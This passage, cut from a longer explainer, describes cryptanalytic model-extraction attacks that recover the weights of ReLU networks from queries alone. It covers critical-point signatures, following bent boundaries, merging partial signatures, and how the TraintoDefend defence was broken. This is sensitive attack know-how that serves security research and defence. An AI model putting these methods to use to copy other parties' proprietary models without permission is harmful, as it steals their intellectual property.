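| 50,000 | 64 | 2^19.2, about 600,000 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 2^20.2, about 1.2 million | 99.98% |

The attack takes about twelve queries per parameter at every network size, consistent with the predicted O(dh) count. The recovered first-layer weights were correct to 23 bits on average, or about one part in eight million. The only comparable earlier result came from Batina and colleagues, who read weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that their average error was more than two thousand times smaller than Batina's.

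On CIFAR-10, copies of networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters matched their targets on every test image, and copies of larger networks matched on more than 99%. The targets were only 29% to 46% accurate, but this doesn't affect the attack, which uses neither training data nor natural images.

Agreement falls slightly in larger networks because about one gradient estimate in 10,000 is substantially wrong, and each of these errors makes one weight substantially wrong. At that rate, a first layer with 100,000 weights would contain about ten bad weights, and a layer with 12,500 would contain about one.

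An error in one weight also causes an error in the bias, because the attacker computes the bias from the weights as −wⱼ·x\*. The weight error alone would do little harm on MNIST, where many pixels are zero, but the bias error affects every input for which the neuron is active. Suppose the attacker measures the first neuron's signature in the example as (1, 1.4) instead of (1, 4/3). The computed bias is then about −1.733 instead of −1.667. At the critical point (1/3, 1), the two errors cancel. At (2, 0), the second coordinate is zero, so only the bias error remains and the neuron's sum is too low by 0.067. The size of the bias error is the weight error times the matching coordinate of x\*, so it can be much larger if the line search found the critical point far from the origin.

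These errors can ruin a copy. Jagielski and colleagues mention a 128-neuron extraction that agreed with its target on only 80% of inputs. It cannot be one of the five behind the 99.98% average, since each of those must have agreed on at least 99.9% of inputs. They repaired such copies by keeping the extracted first-layer weights, adding an adjustable correction to each bias, and training the corrections together with the output layer on data. This raised agreement in the 80% case to 99.75%. Repaired MNIST copies with 100,000 parameters reached 100% agreement on average, and copies with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31%.

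Agreement on labels still makes the recovery look better than it is, because a classifier's label changes only when an error alters which output is largest. Carlini and colleagues ran the unrepaired attack again on a 784-32-1 and a 784-128-1 network and measured the worst errors instead of the average. The worst weight was off by about 0.3 in both (2^−1.7 and 2^−1.8). Even after setting aside one input in a billion, the output error reached about 9 in the smaller network and 28 in the larger one. These figures are compatible with an average precision of 23 bits if almost all weights are very accurate and a few are badly wrong.

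### The first layer of a deep network

The derivation so far used a single hidden layer, but the identity also holds for the first layer of a deeper network. Near a critical point of a first-layer neuron, and away from all other boundaries, every neuron in the later layers stays either active or inactive. The diagonal matrices D₂, …, Dₖ are therefore constant there, and everything after the first layer collapses into a fixed matrix:

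Γ = Aₖ₊₁DₖAₖ⋯D₂A₂.

Close to the critical point, the network is

f(x) = Γ ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + a constant.

This is a network with one hidden layer and Γ as the outgoing weights. For a single output, Γ is a row with one number per first-layer neuron, and the gradient changes by ±Γⱼwⱼ across neuron j's boundary. Carlini and colleagues used this argument to apply the same measurement to deep networks.

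Γ is constant only locally. At another critical point of the same neuron, different later neurons may be active and the factor may differ, but the ratios do not. To see this, keep the example's two hidden neurons, call their outputs h₁ and h₂, and feed them into a second hidden layer:

f = 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1) + 3·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2).

At (1/3, 1), h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so only the first neuron of the new layer is active. The factor for h₁ is 2, and the gradient changes by (6, 8). The point (3, −1) also lies on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, but h₂ is 6 there and both neurons of the new layer are active. The factor is now 2 + 3 = 5, and the gradient changes by (15, 20). Both changes give the signature (1, 4/3).

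This is why the matching measurements that Carlini and colleagues look for come from first-layer neurons. At a deeper neuron's critical point, the measured vector generally depends on which earlier neurons are active there, so it usually appears only once and the attacker sets it aside.

No efficient attack can be guaranteed to copy every deep ReLU network. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that even a shallow ReLU network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient observer can tell from random values. If the network is carefully designed, queries between the intended inputs reveal nothing extra, so no efficient attack can copy it. But someone has to build such a network for that purpose, and ordinary training does not aim to produce one.

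### When two neurons switch together

The identity holds only if exactly one neuron switches between the two measurements. If two switch, the gradient changes by a weighted sum of their rows. In the two-neuron example, both boundaries pass through (0.6, 0.8). Crossing that point from the region where both neurons are inactive to the region where both are active changes the gradient by (9, 2), which is 2·(3, 4) + 3·(1, −2). Dividing by the first entry gives (1, 2/9), which is neither neuron's signature.

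In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, a defence meant to make this happen everywhere. During training, it penalises differences between the weight rows of selected pairs of neurons, in the hope that similar neurons will switch together and spoil the measurement. They reported that existing attacks did not succeed against the protected networks within 48 hours.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* shows why similar rows are not enough. Suppose the attacker steps a distance s each way from a critical point x\* along a direction e. The steps cross the boundary of another first-layer neuron i only if

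|wᵢ·x\* + bᵢ| < s·|wᵢ·e|.

The left side is how far neuron i's sum is from zero at x\*, and the right side is how much the step can change it. Unless the sum is exactly zero, a small enough step won't make it cross zero, however similar the rows are. At (1, 1) in the example, the first neuron's sum is 2 and a step of size s along x₂ changes it by 4s, so the sum can't reach zero if s is below 0.5.

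The researchers tested this on six protected networks with 784 inputs, two to eight hidden layers and 8 to 64 neurons per layer. They stepped in 1,571 directions from each critical point and used the true weights to check which first-layer neurons switched. With steps of 10⁻⁴·⁵ or less, no step crossed two boundaries. At 10⁻⁴, 15 out of 301,632 steps crossed two boundaries in one network, and none did in the other five. At 10⁻³, some steps did in all six networks, including 3.4% of steps in the network with 64 neurons per layer.

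The earlier attack had failed for a different reason. Its software treated two measured rows as the same neuron if enough of their scaled entries agreed, and ten matches were enough for rows with 784 entries. Distinct but similar neurons easily passed that test, so the software merged their measurements. The replacement rule compares whole rows. For measured rows p and q, it finds the factor λ that brings λq closest to p, then checks that the remaining difference is small and that the same λ matches the biases. For the changes (6, 8) and (15, 20) found above, λ is 0.4 and the difference is zero. The corresponding biases, also unscaled, are −10 and −25, and 0.4 times −25 is −10, so the rule assigns both measurements to one neuron.

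With this rule, recovery of first-layer signatures rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks. The largest relative error in each network was between 2^−24.0 and 2^−22.3 (roughly one part in 17 million and one part in 5 million). The network with eight hidden layers was among the most accurate, with a largest error of 2^−23.98.

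## What do the bends in a deeper neuron's boundary reveal?

Rolnick and Körding recovered later layers from the critical points of deeper neurons, which a first-layer attack discards. A deeper neuron's boundary is flat while the earlier neurons keep their states, and it bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's boundary. The attacker can compute the weight between the two neurons from that bend.

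### Why the boundary bends

Take a neuron in the second hidden layer. Its sum is

s(x) = W₁h₁(x) + … + Wₙhₙ(x) + b,

where hⱼ is the output of first-layer neuron j, whose weight row is wⱼ. As long as the same first-layer neurons stay active, s is linear, and only those neurons contribute to its gradient:

∇s = the sum of Wⱼwⱼ over all first-layer neurons active at x.

The boundary s = 0 is then a piece of a hyperplane, and ∇s is a normal of that piece, meaning a vector perpendicular to it.

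When the deeper neuron's boundary crosses the boundary of neuron j, neuron j switches on or off, so ∇s gains or loses the term Wⱼwⱼ. Because s is continuous, the deeper neuron's boundary continues from the same point, but with a new normal. It keeps its direction only if Wⱼwⱼ is zero or parallel to the old normal, which has probability zero in a network with at least two inputs and weights drawn from a continuous distribution.

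Two neurons in the same layer have no weight between them, so switching one on or off does not change the other's sum, and their boundaries cross without bending.

The two hidden neurons of the running example have outputs h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1). We can see the bends by adding a neuron in a second hidden layer with the sum h₁ + 2h₂ − 4.

| Active in the first layer | The new neuron's sum | Its boundary there | Normal |
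|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron only | 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 9 | runs up and to the left from (1.4, 1.2) | (3, 4) |
| both | 5x₁ − 7 | vertical, from (1.4, 1.2) down to (1.4, 0.2) | (5, 0) |
| second neuron only | 2x₁ − 4x₂ − 2 | runs down and to the left from (1.4, 0.2) | (2, −4) |
| neither | −4 | none | none |

The three pieces form one bent line, and the deeper neuron is active to its right. The bend at (1.4, 1.2) lies on the second neuron's boundary, x₁ − 2x₂ = −1. The normal changes there by (5, 0) − (3, 4) = (2, −4), which is the connecting weight, 2, times the second neuron's row, (1, −2). The bend at (1.4, 0.2) lies on the first neuron's boundary. The normal changes there by (5, 0) − (2, −4) = (3, 4), which is the connecting weight, 1, times the first neuron's row.

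### Sorting neurons into layers

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, called these boundaries bent hyperplanes. They proved that, for almost all weights, such a boundary coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers, so it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. Rolnick and Körding added that, for almost all weights, the boundary also bends at every such intersection if the network is fully connected and its neighbouring regions all have different linear maps.

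The point where two neurons' boundaries cross therefore shows which neuron, if either, is deeper. If one boundary bends and the other goes straight through, the neuron whose boundary bends is in the later layer. If neither bends, the two neurons share a layer. Both can bend only if a third boundary passes through the same point, which is extremely unlikely. In the example, the new neuron's boundary bends at (1.4, 1.2) while the line x₁ − 2x₂ = −1 continues straight, so the new neuron is deeper. The two first-layer lines cross at (0.6, 0.8), and neither bends.

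First-layer boundaries are flat everywhere because there are no earlier boundaries for them to bend at. A deeper boundary could be flat everywhere only if it crossed no first-layer boundary, which would require it to be parallel to all of them. This is impossible if two first-layer boundaries are not parallel to each other.

An attacker can therefore find the width of the first layer by counting the boundaries that are complete hyperplanes, and work out the rest of the architecture from the crossings. The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, in contrast, assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture.

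### From a bend to a weight

The table lists the true normals, but tracing the boundary gives only their directions. For example, (1, 0) and (5, 0) are both normal to a vertical line. The lengths matter because the weight depends on the difference between two normals, and we can find the missing length from the bend.

Let u be a normal of the piece where the earlier neuron j is inactive, and v a normal of the piece where it is active. The new neuron's row has an arbitrary scale anyway, so the attacker can take u as the true gradient on its side. The true gradient on the other side is then c·v for some unknown number c, and

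c·v − u = Wⱼwⱼ.

The attacker has measured u and v and already knows wⱼ from the first layer. Only c and Wⱼ are unknown, and there is one equation for each input coordinate, so two coordinates are enough. The solution is unique unless v and wⱼ are parallel, which they can't be if the two boundaries cross.

At (1.4, 1.2), the attacker takes u = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The equation is

c·(1, 0) − (3, 4) = W₂·(1, −2).

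The second coordinate gives −4 = −2W₂, so W₂ = 2. The first gives c − 3 = 2, so c = 5, and the normal of the vertical piece is (5, 0).

The attacker needs that length at the next bend, (1.4, 0.2). Below it, the boundary's normal has direction (1, −2) and the first neuron is inactive, so the equation is (5, 0) − c·(1, −2) = W₁·(3, 4), which gives W₁ = 1 and c = 2. Both weights are on the same scale because the attacker kept the length of the vertical piece's normal instead of choosing a new one. The bias follows from any critical point. At (1.4, 1.2), h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 0, so 1·4 + 2·0 + b = 0 and b = −4.

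If the attacker had started with u = (0.6, 0.8), every number in the row would be a fifth as large, but the row would describe the same boundary. The scale of the earlier rows doesn't matter either. An attacker who has the first neuron's row as (1, 4/3) instead of (3, 4) gets W₁ = 3, and the larger weight exactly makes up for the smaller h₁. The signs of the earlier layer's neurons may still be unknown. Rolnick and Körding determine them by comparing several regions in further equations.

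With more than two inputs, the equation also gives the attacker a way to check for errors. Two boundaries in d-dimensional space cross along a set with d − 2 dimensions. The vectors u, v and wⱼ are all perpendicular to that set, so they lie in one plane. If the measured vectors don't, the attacker has measured them inaccurately or matched the bend to the wrong neuron.

The same equation works deeper in the network. For a neuron in layer k and an earlier neuron in layer k − 1, the attacker replaces the row wⱼ with the gradient of the earlier neuron's sum, which can be computed from the recovered layers without any queries. A bend at a boundary two or more layers back is less informative, because that switch affects the new neuron through several neurons in between and so combines several weights. Solving the equation there still gives the new length c, which keeps the scale consistent along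 the rest of the boundary.

### The conditions for recovering a whole network

Rolnick and Körding turned this calculation into a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. It has three conditions:

- Neighbouring regions have different linear maps, which they call the Linear Regions Assumption.
- The boundary of every neuron is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece.
- The boundaries of any two neurons with a weight between them intersect.

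Under these conditions, the creases alone determine the architecture and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and rescaling, except for a set of networks with probability zero. An attacker can approximate the creases by queries, and so recover the network from its outputs, according to a companion theorem. Once the hidden layers are known, ordinary queries determine the output layer, as they did for the two-neuron network.

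The proof works by induction. Suppose the attacker knows all layers up to k − 1, apart from the neuron signs of layer k − 1. The attacker follows the boundary of a neuron in layer k from one region into the next. Each step crosses a known boundary and gives one equation of the kind above. The neuron's boundary is connected, so the attacker can reach every part of it. It also meets the boundary of every neuron in layer k − 1, so every incoming weight affects some bend. The completed rows also determine the missing signs of layer k − 1. Layer k is then known apart from its own signs, and the argument repeats.

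Later work stated the conditions more exactly. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) spell out the condition behind "almost all": any k boundaries that meet must do so in a set with k dimensions fewer than the input space, which happens for almost all weights. They also point out that the Linear Regions Assumption has to hold only near the crossings, not on the whole input space. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) likewise states the assumption for a chosen set of inputs, and it defines a boundary as the points where a neuron changes its behaviour instead of where its sum is zero. The two definitions agree for almost all parameters, but they differ for a second-layer neuron without a bias, because its sum is zero throughout any region where the whole first layer is inactive.

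### Following a boundary

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm starts with the critical points from the line search. Around each one, it queries the network along many short segments, finds where they cross the boundary, and fits a hyperplane to the crossings by linear regression. It then tests whether the boundary is a complete hyperplane by picking points on the fitted hyperplane far from the critical point and searching a short segment around each for a crease. If the creases are there, the neuron is in the first layer, and the hyperplane's equation gives its weights and bias up to a factor. If not, the algorithm keeps the critical point for later.

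In the example, suppose the line search finds a critical point at (0.2, 2.1). The fit gives the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 9, which also passes through (3, 0). The output has no crease at (3, 0), because the boundary bends downwards at (1.4, 1.2). The critical point therefore belongs to a deeper neuron.

For the next layer, the attacker starts from one of the points kept back and moves along the local hyperplane. The attacker can compute the distance to the nearest known boundary from the recovered layers, without any queries. From (0.2, 2.1) in the direction (4, −3), the path is parallel to the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 and meets x₁ − 2x₂ = −1 after 0.3 steps, at (1.4, 1.2). The attacker then makes a few queries to check that the new neuron's boundary reaches that point. If it does, the attacker fits a new hyperplane on the far side, solves for the weight, and continues to (1.4, 0.2).

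If the neuron's boundary isn't where the attacker calculated, it must have bent at another boundary that the attacker doesn't know yet. The neuron is then deeper than the current layer, and the attacker returns its point to the store. Otherwise the walk continues until it has crossed every boundary of the previous layer or taken a set number of steps.

With many inputs, the attacker can move away from a point in many directions. Choosing one at random works but is somewhat slow. Rolnick and Körding pick an earlier neuron whose boundary the walk hasn't crossed yet, compute where that boundary would lie if the same neurons stayed active, and choose the direction that brings the walk closest to it. Carlini and colleagues later used a similar walk to collect critical points for finding neuron signs.

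Following a deeper neuron's boundary only requires the attacker to choose ordinary inputs to the network. Treating the first layer's outputs as the inputs of a smaller network, and repeating the first-layer method on it, would require the attacker to set those outputs freely, which is usually impossible. The outputs are never negative, and if the first layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, most combinations of outputs never occur. Even when a combination does occur, finding an input that produces it is hard in general.

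### How well it worked

Rolnick and Körding tested the first-layer method on networks with two to four hidden layers. They varied the width of the first hidden layer and kept the others at 10 neurons. Some networks were untrained, with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and random weights. Others were trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points with 10 coordinates each, and a third group was trained to classify MNIST digits from 784 pixels. They ran the method five times for each MNIST setting and 40 times for each of the others. They say no earlier method had recovered even the first layer of a network with two or more hidden layers.

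The errors in the weights and biases were very small in all three groups. The success on trained networks matters most because training could have arranged the boundaries in ways that random weights do not.

The number of queries for the first layer grew in proportion to its width. This roughly fits their estimate of

O(n_in · (n₁ + n₂ + …) · log n₁)

queries, where n_in is the number of inputs and n₁, n₂, … are the widths of the hidden layers. The logarithm counts the search lines and the sum counts the crossings on each, as estimated for the line search, and fitting a hyperplane at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to n_in. In a network whose layers all have the same width, this is only a logarithmic factor more than the number of weights. For later layers, the count depends on how easily the walk reaches the crossings. In a favourable arrangement it also grows in proportion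 to the number of weights, since one crossing is enough for each.

The evidence for later layers is thinner. All the reported second-layer recoveries come from networks with two hidden layers and 10 neurons in the first, and the results are averaged over four runs. The method sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights, but the weights it found were accurate.

Carlini and colleagues ran the method as a comparison for their own attack. On a 10-10-10-1 network, the largest weight error was 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, after some four million queries. On a 10-20-20-1 network, which also has two hidden layers, the method failed in all ten attempts. The theorem holds at any depth, but the implementation did not reach past two hidden layers. Rolnick and Körding note that a network's owner can defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

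The obvious alternative, training a new network to imitate the target, completely failed to recover the original weights when tested, even with the architecture known in advance.

### Boundaries that never meet

The condition most likely to fail is that the boundaries of connected neurons intersect. If two boundaries never cross, there is no bend from which to compute the weight between the neurons. In some cases this is a weakness of the method, but in others the network's outputs don't determine the weight.

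The clearest case is a pair of neurons that are never active together. Suppose a network has a single input x, two first-layer neurons with outputs p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x − 1), and a second-layer neuron with output ReLU(p + w·q − 1), where w is negative. The second-layer neuron is active only for x above 1, where q is zero. Changing w from −2 to −3 changes no output, so no attack based on outputs could recover w.

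Rolnick and Körding list three more cases in which two boundaries don't intersect. The later neuron may be active only when the earlier one is, it may be inactive only when the earlier one is, or at least one of the two may be active at every input. Whether these cases leave something undetermined depends on the rest of the network.

With the new neuron in the running example changed to 2h₂ − h₁ − 4, the sum can be positive only if h₂ is greater than 2, so the neuron's boundary never touches the second neuron's boundary, where h₂ is zero. If the new neuron is the only one in its layer, the output is constant near the second neuron's whole boundary and has no crease there. Changing the second neuron's bias from 1 to 2 and the new neuron's bias from −4 to −6 then gives a network with the same output on every input, although no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. The outputs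 match because 2h₂ rises by 2 wherever the new neuron is active, which cancels the change in its bias, and the new neuron stays inactive everywhere else.

### Boundaries hidden by an inactive layer

Part of a boundary can also be hidden while the rest stays visible. If the neuron with the sum h₁ + 2h₂ − 4 is again the only one in the second hidden layer, the whole layer is inactive and the output is constant everywhere to the left of its bent boundary. So the first neuron's line, 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, produces a crease only where x₁ is greater than 1.4. A test for a complete hyperplane would find no crease at (−1, 2), which is also on the line, and would wrongly exclude the neuron from the first layer.

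The visible half of the line is still enough to identify it. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved the following for networks with two hidden layers and almost all weights. If some second-layer neuron is active at even one point of a first-layer boundary, then every other such network with the same architecture and outputs has that boundary too. At (3, −1), for example, h₂ is 6 and the later neuron's sum is 8, so the first neuron's line is fixed. The requirement that the whole hyperplane be visible is therefore a limitation of the algorithm. A first-layer boundary can remain undetermined only if it is hidden along its entire length, like the second neuron's boundary under the sum 2h₂ − h₁ − 4.

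Gegenfurtner and colleagues also constructed networks in which each pair of consecutive layers, on its own, has unique weights up to reordering and rescaling, but the whole network does not. So checking the layers two at a time is not enough to show that the outputs determine all the weights.

### Boundaries in several pieces, or closed on themselves

A neuron whose input sum is 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals 1 − |x₁|, has a boundary made of two separate lines, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. An attacker who follows one line never reaches the other and may miss the crossings on it. Rolnick and Körding consider this easy to fix, because an attacker who finds both pieces independently can recognise that they belong to the same neuron and combine the weights. They expect boundaries to be connected in general unless there are few inputs.

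If the sum also includes −ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), it becomes 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, and the boundary is a small square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The walk works unchanged on a closed boundary, but the line search may never find a first point on it. Each of Rolnick and Körding's distant segments is tangent at its midpoint to a large sphere around the origin, so none can hit a closed boundary inside the sphere. Rolnick and Körding suggest that choosing the lines more carefully may help.

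### How often the weights are fully determined

For most architectures, weight recovery can succeed or fail, each with positive probability. Grigsby and colleagues proved that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weights with positive probability allows no changes that preserve the network's function except reordering and rescaling neurons. But for every architecture with a hidden layer, the weights that allow other such changes also have positive probability. For example, a neuron in a later hidden layer never switches on if its weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs are never negative. Small changes to its weights therefore don't affect the network's output.

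To estimate how common such freedom is, they generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures, with hidden layers as wide as the input. For each network, they computed how the output at many random inputs responds to a small change in each parameter, and counted the independent ways the function can change. If the count reaches its theoretical maximum, rescaling is the only small parameter change that leaves the function the same.

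| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum. The share is higher for wider networks, possibly because a boundary has to curve away in every dimension to avoid another one, which becomes less likely as dimensions are added. When the researchers kept the number of inputs at 5 and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. In both cases, the share is lower for deeper networks.

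These figures are a weaker guide to an actual extraction than they may seem. The random inputs can miss an effect that appears only in a small part of the input space, so the true shares may be higher. The networks were also untrained. A single undetermined weight puts a network below the maximum, even though Rolnick and Körding's method would still recover the weights whose bends it can reach.

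## How did the 2020 attack recover deeper layers?

Carlini and colleagues recovered many of a deeper neuron's weights at once from a single critical point, using the same kind of measurement as in the first layer. Rolnick and Körding had needed a separate crossing for each weight.

Deeper layers are harder to recover than the first because the attacker can't move a neuron's inputs one at a time, and at any given point about half of those inputs are stuck at zero. Carlini and colleagues first present their solution for exact arithmetic and deal with rounding separately.

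### Sorting critical points by layer

A line search finds critical points from all layers mixed together. The attacker can exclude points from layers already recovered by computing where the neurons in those layers switch. This works even before the neurons' signs are known, because a row and its negative have the same boundary. The remaining points come from layer j, the layer being recovered, and from deeper layers.

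Carlini and colleagues run the recovery on every critical point as if it belonged to layer j, without first sorting the points by layer, and compare the results. Two points from the same layer-j neuron give the same row up to a scale factor, so the correct rows recur. Points from deeper neurons should give unrelated vectors, which the attacker discards.

To see why, take a neuron in layer j + 1 with weights W₁, W₂, … on the neurons of layer j, whose own rows are w₁, w₂, …. An attacker who mistakes it for a layer-j neuron measures a multiple of

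the sum of Wᵢwᵢ over all layer-j neurons active at the point.

This sum gains or loses a term whenever a layer-j neuron switches on or off. So two points generally agree only if the same layer-j neurons are active at both. If each of 20 neurons were active half the time, independently of the others, that would happen for about one pair of points in a million (2⁻²⁰). Real neurons are not independent, so agreement is more common. Later work found the argument too optimistic for deep networks.

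It already fails in a very small network. Take the running example's first layer, with outputs h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 1), and let the network be

f = 5·ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 4) + 1.

The later neuron's boundary has three pieces, with normals (3, 4), (5, 0) and (2, −4). Treated as first-layer points, critical points on these pieces give the signatures (1, 4/3), (1, 0) and (1, −2). Points on different pieces have different signatures, as they should, but any two points on the same piece have the same signature. Only one first-layer neuron is active on each of the pieces with signatures (1, 4/3) and (1, −2), so each signature matches that neuron's and only the biases differ. Sorting by recurrence works only if the boundary has so many pieces that two random critical points rarely fall on the same one.

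According to *Navigating the Deep*, the 2020 attack counts a group of matching measurements as a neuron of the current layer once the group contains more than two critical points. It stops searching when the number of these groups equals the layer's width.

### One equation for each direction

The attacker cannot change the outputs of layer j − 1 one at a time, so they move the input in random directions and use the layers already recovered to compute how those outputs change.

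Let x\* be a critical point of a layer-j neuron with row w. Close to x\*, the same earlier neurons stay active, so a step of size s in direction r changes the outputs of layer j − 1 by s·Mr, where

M = Dⱼ₋₁Aⱼ₋₁⋯D₁A₁.

The attacker knows every matrix in this product. The neuron's sum is zero at x\*, so it is s(w·Mr) after a step forward and −s(w·Mr) after a step back. If w·Mr isn't zero, one of these is positive and passes through the ReLU, while the other becomes zero. Every other neuron keeps its state, so its contribution cancels in the second difference:

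(f(x\* + sr) + f(x\* − sr) − 2f(x\*)) / s = c·|w·Mr|.

The unknown number c measures how strongly the output responds to this neuron through the later layers. It is the same for every direction at x\*, so dividing each second difference by the one in a reference direction r₁ cancels it. This gives only the absolute values of the ratios, so the attacker recovers their signs as in the first layer, by also stepping in the combined direction r₁ + rᵢ.

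Let yᵢ be the resulting signed ratio for direction rᵢ, so that y₁ = 1. The attacker then has a system of linear equations for the entries of w,

w·(Mrᵢ) = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, m.

The solution is the neuron's signature, scaled so that the reference direction gives 1.

In the example, (1.4, 0.5) is a critical point of the later neuron, and both first-layer neurons are active there. The matrix M has rows (3, 4) and (1, −2).

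| Direction | Change in (h₁, h₂) per unit step | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (7, −1) | 25 |
| (2, −1) | (2, 4) | 50 |
| both together, (3, 0) | (9, 3) | 75 |

Since 75 = 25 + 50, the first two effects have the same sign, and y₂ = 50/25 = 2. The equations are

7w₁ − w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + 4w₂ = 2,

with the solution (0.2, 0.4). This is the true row, (1, 2), divided by 5. The bias follows from the critical point, as in the first layer, except that the attacker has to use the computed values h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = 1.4 instead of the inputs. It is −(0.2·1.2 + 0.4·1.4) = −0.8, the true −4 divided by 5.

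### How many directions, and what rank?

The unknowns are the weights from the neurons in layer j − 1 that are active at x\*, so the attacker needs at least as many directions as there are active neurons. *Navigating the Deep* uses one direction for every neuron in layer j − 1, active or not, which is always enough.

Carlini and colleagues specify one more direction than the width of layer j. Taken literally, that can be too few when the previous layer is wider. In a 40-20-10-10-1 network, the second hidden layer would get 11 directions, but each row of its weight matrix has 20 entries, and more than 11 of them may be unknown at a given point.

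The measurement takes 4m − 1 queries in all, one for f(x\*) and two for the second difference along each of the m directions and their m − 1 combinations. For a previous layer of 20 neurons, this is at most 79 queries, regardless of how many inputs the network has.

Abad and colleagues start from the change in the full gradient instead. This change equals ±c times wM, and the attacker can also solve for w from it. At (1.4, 0.5) the change is (25, 0), and solving gives (5, 10), again a multiple of (1, 2).

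Even with enough directions, the system has a unique solution only if the rank of M equals the number of active neurons in layer j − 1. The rank is the number of independent ways that layer's outputs can change when the input changes. It can't exceed the number of inputs or the number of active neurons in any earlier layer.

When the attack targets the second hidden layer of a 10-20-20-1 network, M has rank at most 10 because the network has 10 inputs. If 12 first-layer neurons are active at a critical point, there are 12 unknowns and at most 10 independent equations. Further random directions only produce combinations of equations the attacker already has. If each of the 20 first-layer neurons were active half the time, independently, about 41% of critical points would be unusable for this reason. The attack can still succeed using the other points. Usable points become scarcer in deeper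 layers, which is one reason recovery later stalled.

The equation at a bend doesn't have this limit, because it contains only one unknown weight however many neurons are active. But it works only where the two neurons' boundaries cross. The linear system can recover a weight without a crossing, as long as the later neuron has a usable critical point where the earlier neuron is active.

### Merging partial signatures

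An inactive neuron in the previous layer outputs zero at x\* and at all nearby points, so its weight has no effect on the measurement. The attacker therefore obtains a partial signature that lacks the entries for inactive neurons. Carlini and colleagues expect about half the entries to be missing on average. A critical point at which the whole previous layer is active may not exist, so the attacker cannot always avoid the problem by searching for one.

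They combine several points of the same neuron instead. Suppose two critical points give the partial signatures

(1, −2, ?, 3) and (?, 4, 5, −6).

Both contain the second and fourth entries. The ratios are 4/(−2) = −2 and −6/3 = −2, so a single factor fits both. Dividing the second signature by −2 gives (?, −2, −2.5, 3), and together they give

(1, −2, −2.5, 3).

The factor may be negative because the sign of each measurement is still unknown. If the second signature had been (?, 4, 5, −7), the ratios would have been −2 and −7/3. Since these differ, the two points would belong to different neurons.

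The same comparison therefore fills in missing weights and shows which points belong to the same neuron. This works in hidden layers even though two points of the same neuron rarely give the same set of entries there. Two partial signatures with no entries in common can still be merged into the same row if a third overlaps with both. *Navigating the Deep* points out that such merging can produce a complete row even if no region of the input space has all the relevant earlier neurons active at once.

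Partial signatures share fewer entries when the previous layer is narrow. Comparing two of them takes at least two shared entries, because some scaling factor always fits a single entry. If each neuron in the previous layer were active half the time, independently, two partial signatures would share a quarter of the full signature's entries on average. With 10 neurons in that layer, 24% of pairs would share fewer than two entries, compared with 2.4% for 20 neurons.

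### When merging can confuse two neurons

Suppose the attacker merges two partial signatures only if they share at least γ entries and one factor fits all of them. This rule can't merge signatures from different neurons as long as no two rows of the layer are proportional on any γ entries. Carlini and colleagues rule out only rows that are proportional on γ + 1 entries, but the condition should use γ. With γ = 1, their wording would let the attacker merge two signatures that share a single entry.

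For weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, γ = 2 is enough in exact arithmetic, because two different rows almost never have the same ratio between two entries. Abad and colleagues call this the method's implicit assumption. *Navigating the Deep* requires in its summary only that no two rows be identical, which is too weak. The rows (1, −2, 5, 3) and (2, −4, 7, 6) differ, but their first, second and fourth entries are proportional. If the third neuron of the previous layer is inactive at both critical points, the attacker would merge measurements of two neurons into one row.

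The bias can help to tell neurons apart. Inactive neurons contribute nothing to w·h(x\*), where h(x\*) is the previous layer's output vector, so even a partial signature determines the bias, scaled by the same factor as the weights. The bias can then be compared like one more shared entry. In the example, the critical point (0.2, 2.1) gives the partial signature (1, ?) with bias −4, since h₁ = 4 there, and the point (1.4, 0.5) gives (1, 2) with the same bias. These signatures share only one known weight, but the equal biases confirm that they match. The bias also distinguishes neurons whose weight rows are proportional but whose boundaries differ. If the biases are in the same proportion as the rows, the boundaries coincide and no measurement of this kind can separate the neurons.

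TraintoDefend, a training method meant to stop extraction by making neurons similar, tests the merging condition. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, report that it changed accuracy by less than 1% and held off an attack that had extracted the unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and 4 hours. They can restrict it to the first layer, since an attacker needs that layer to reach the others. But similar rows are still not proportional, so the merging condition still holds in exact arithmetic. The attack fails because its software accepts approximate agreement on a small number of entries. Kurian and Aysu report that the attack finds too few groups, and they say that the defence does not improve theoretical security. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* found no false matches in four unprotected networks, but 50,074 in a protected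 network with 64 first-layer neurons, and these joined all 64 into one group. The corrected comparison recovered every first-layer signature, but the researchers did not test deeper layers, where partial signatures leave fewer entries to compare.

### Filling the remaining gaps

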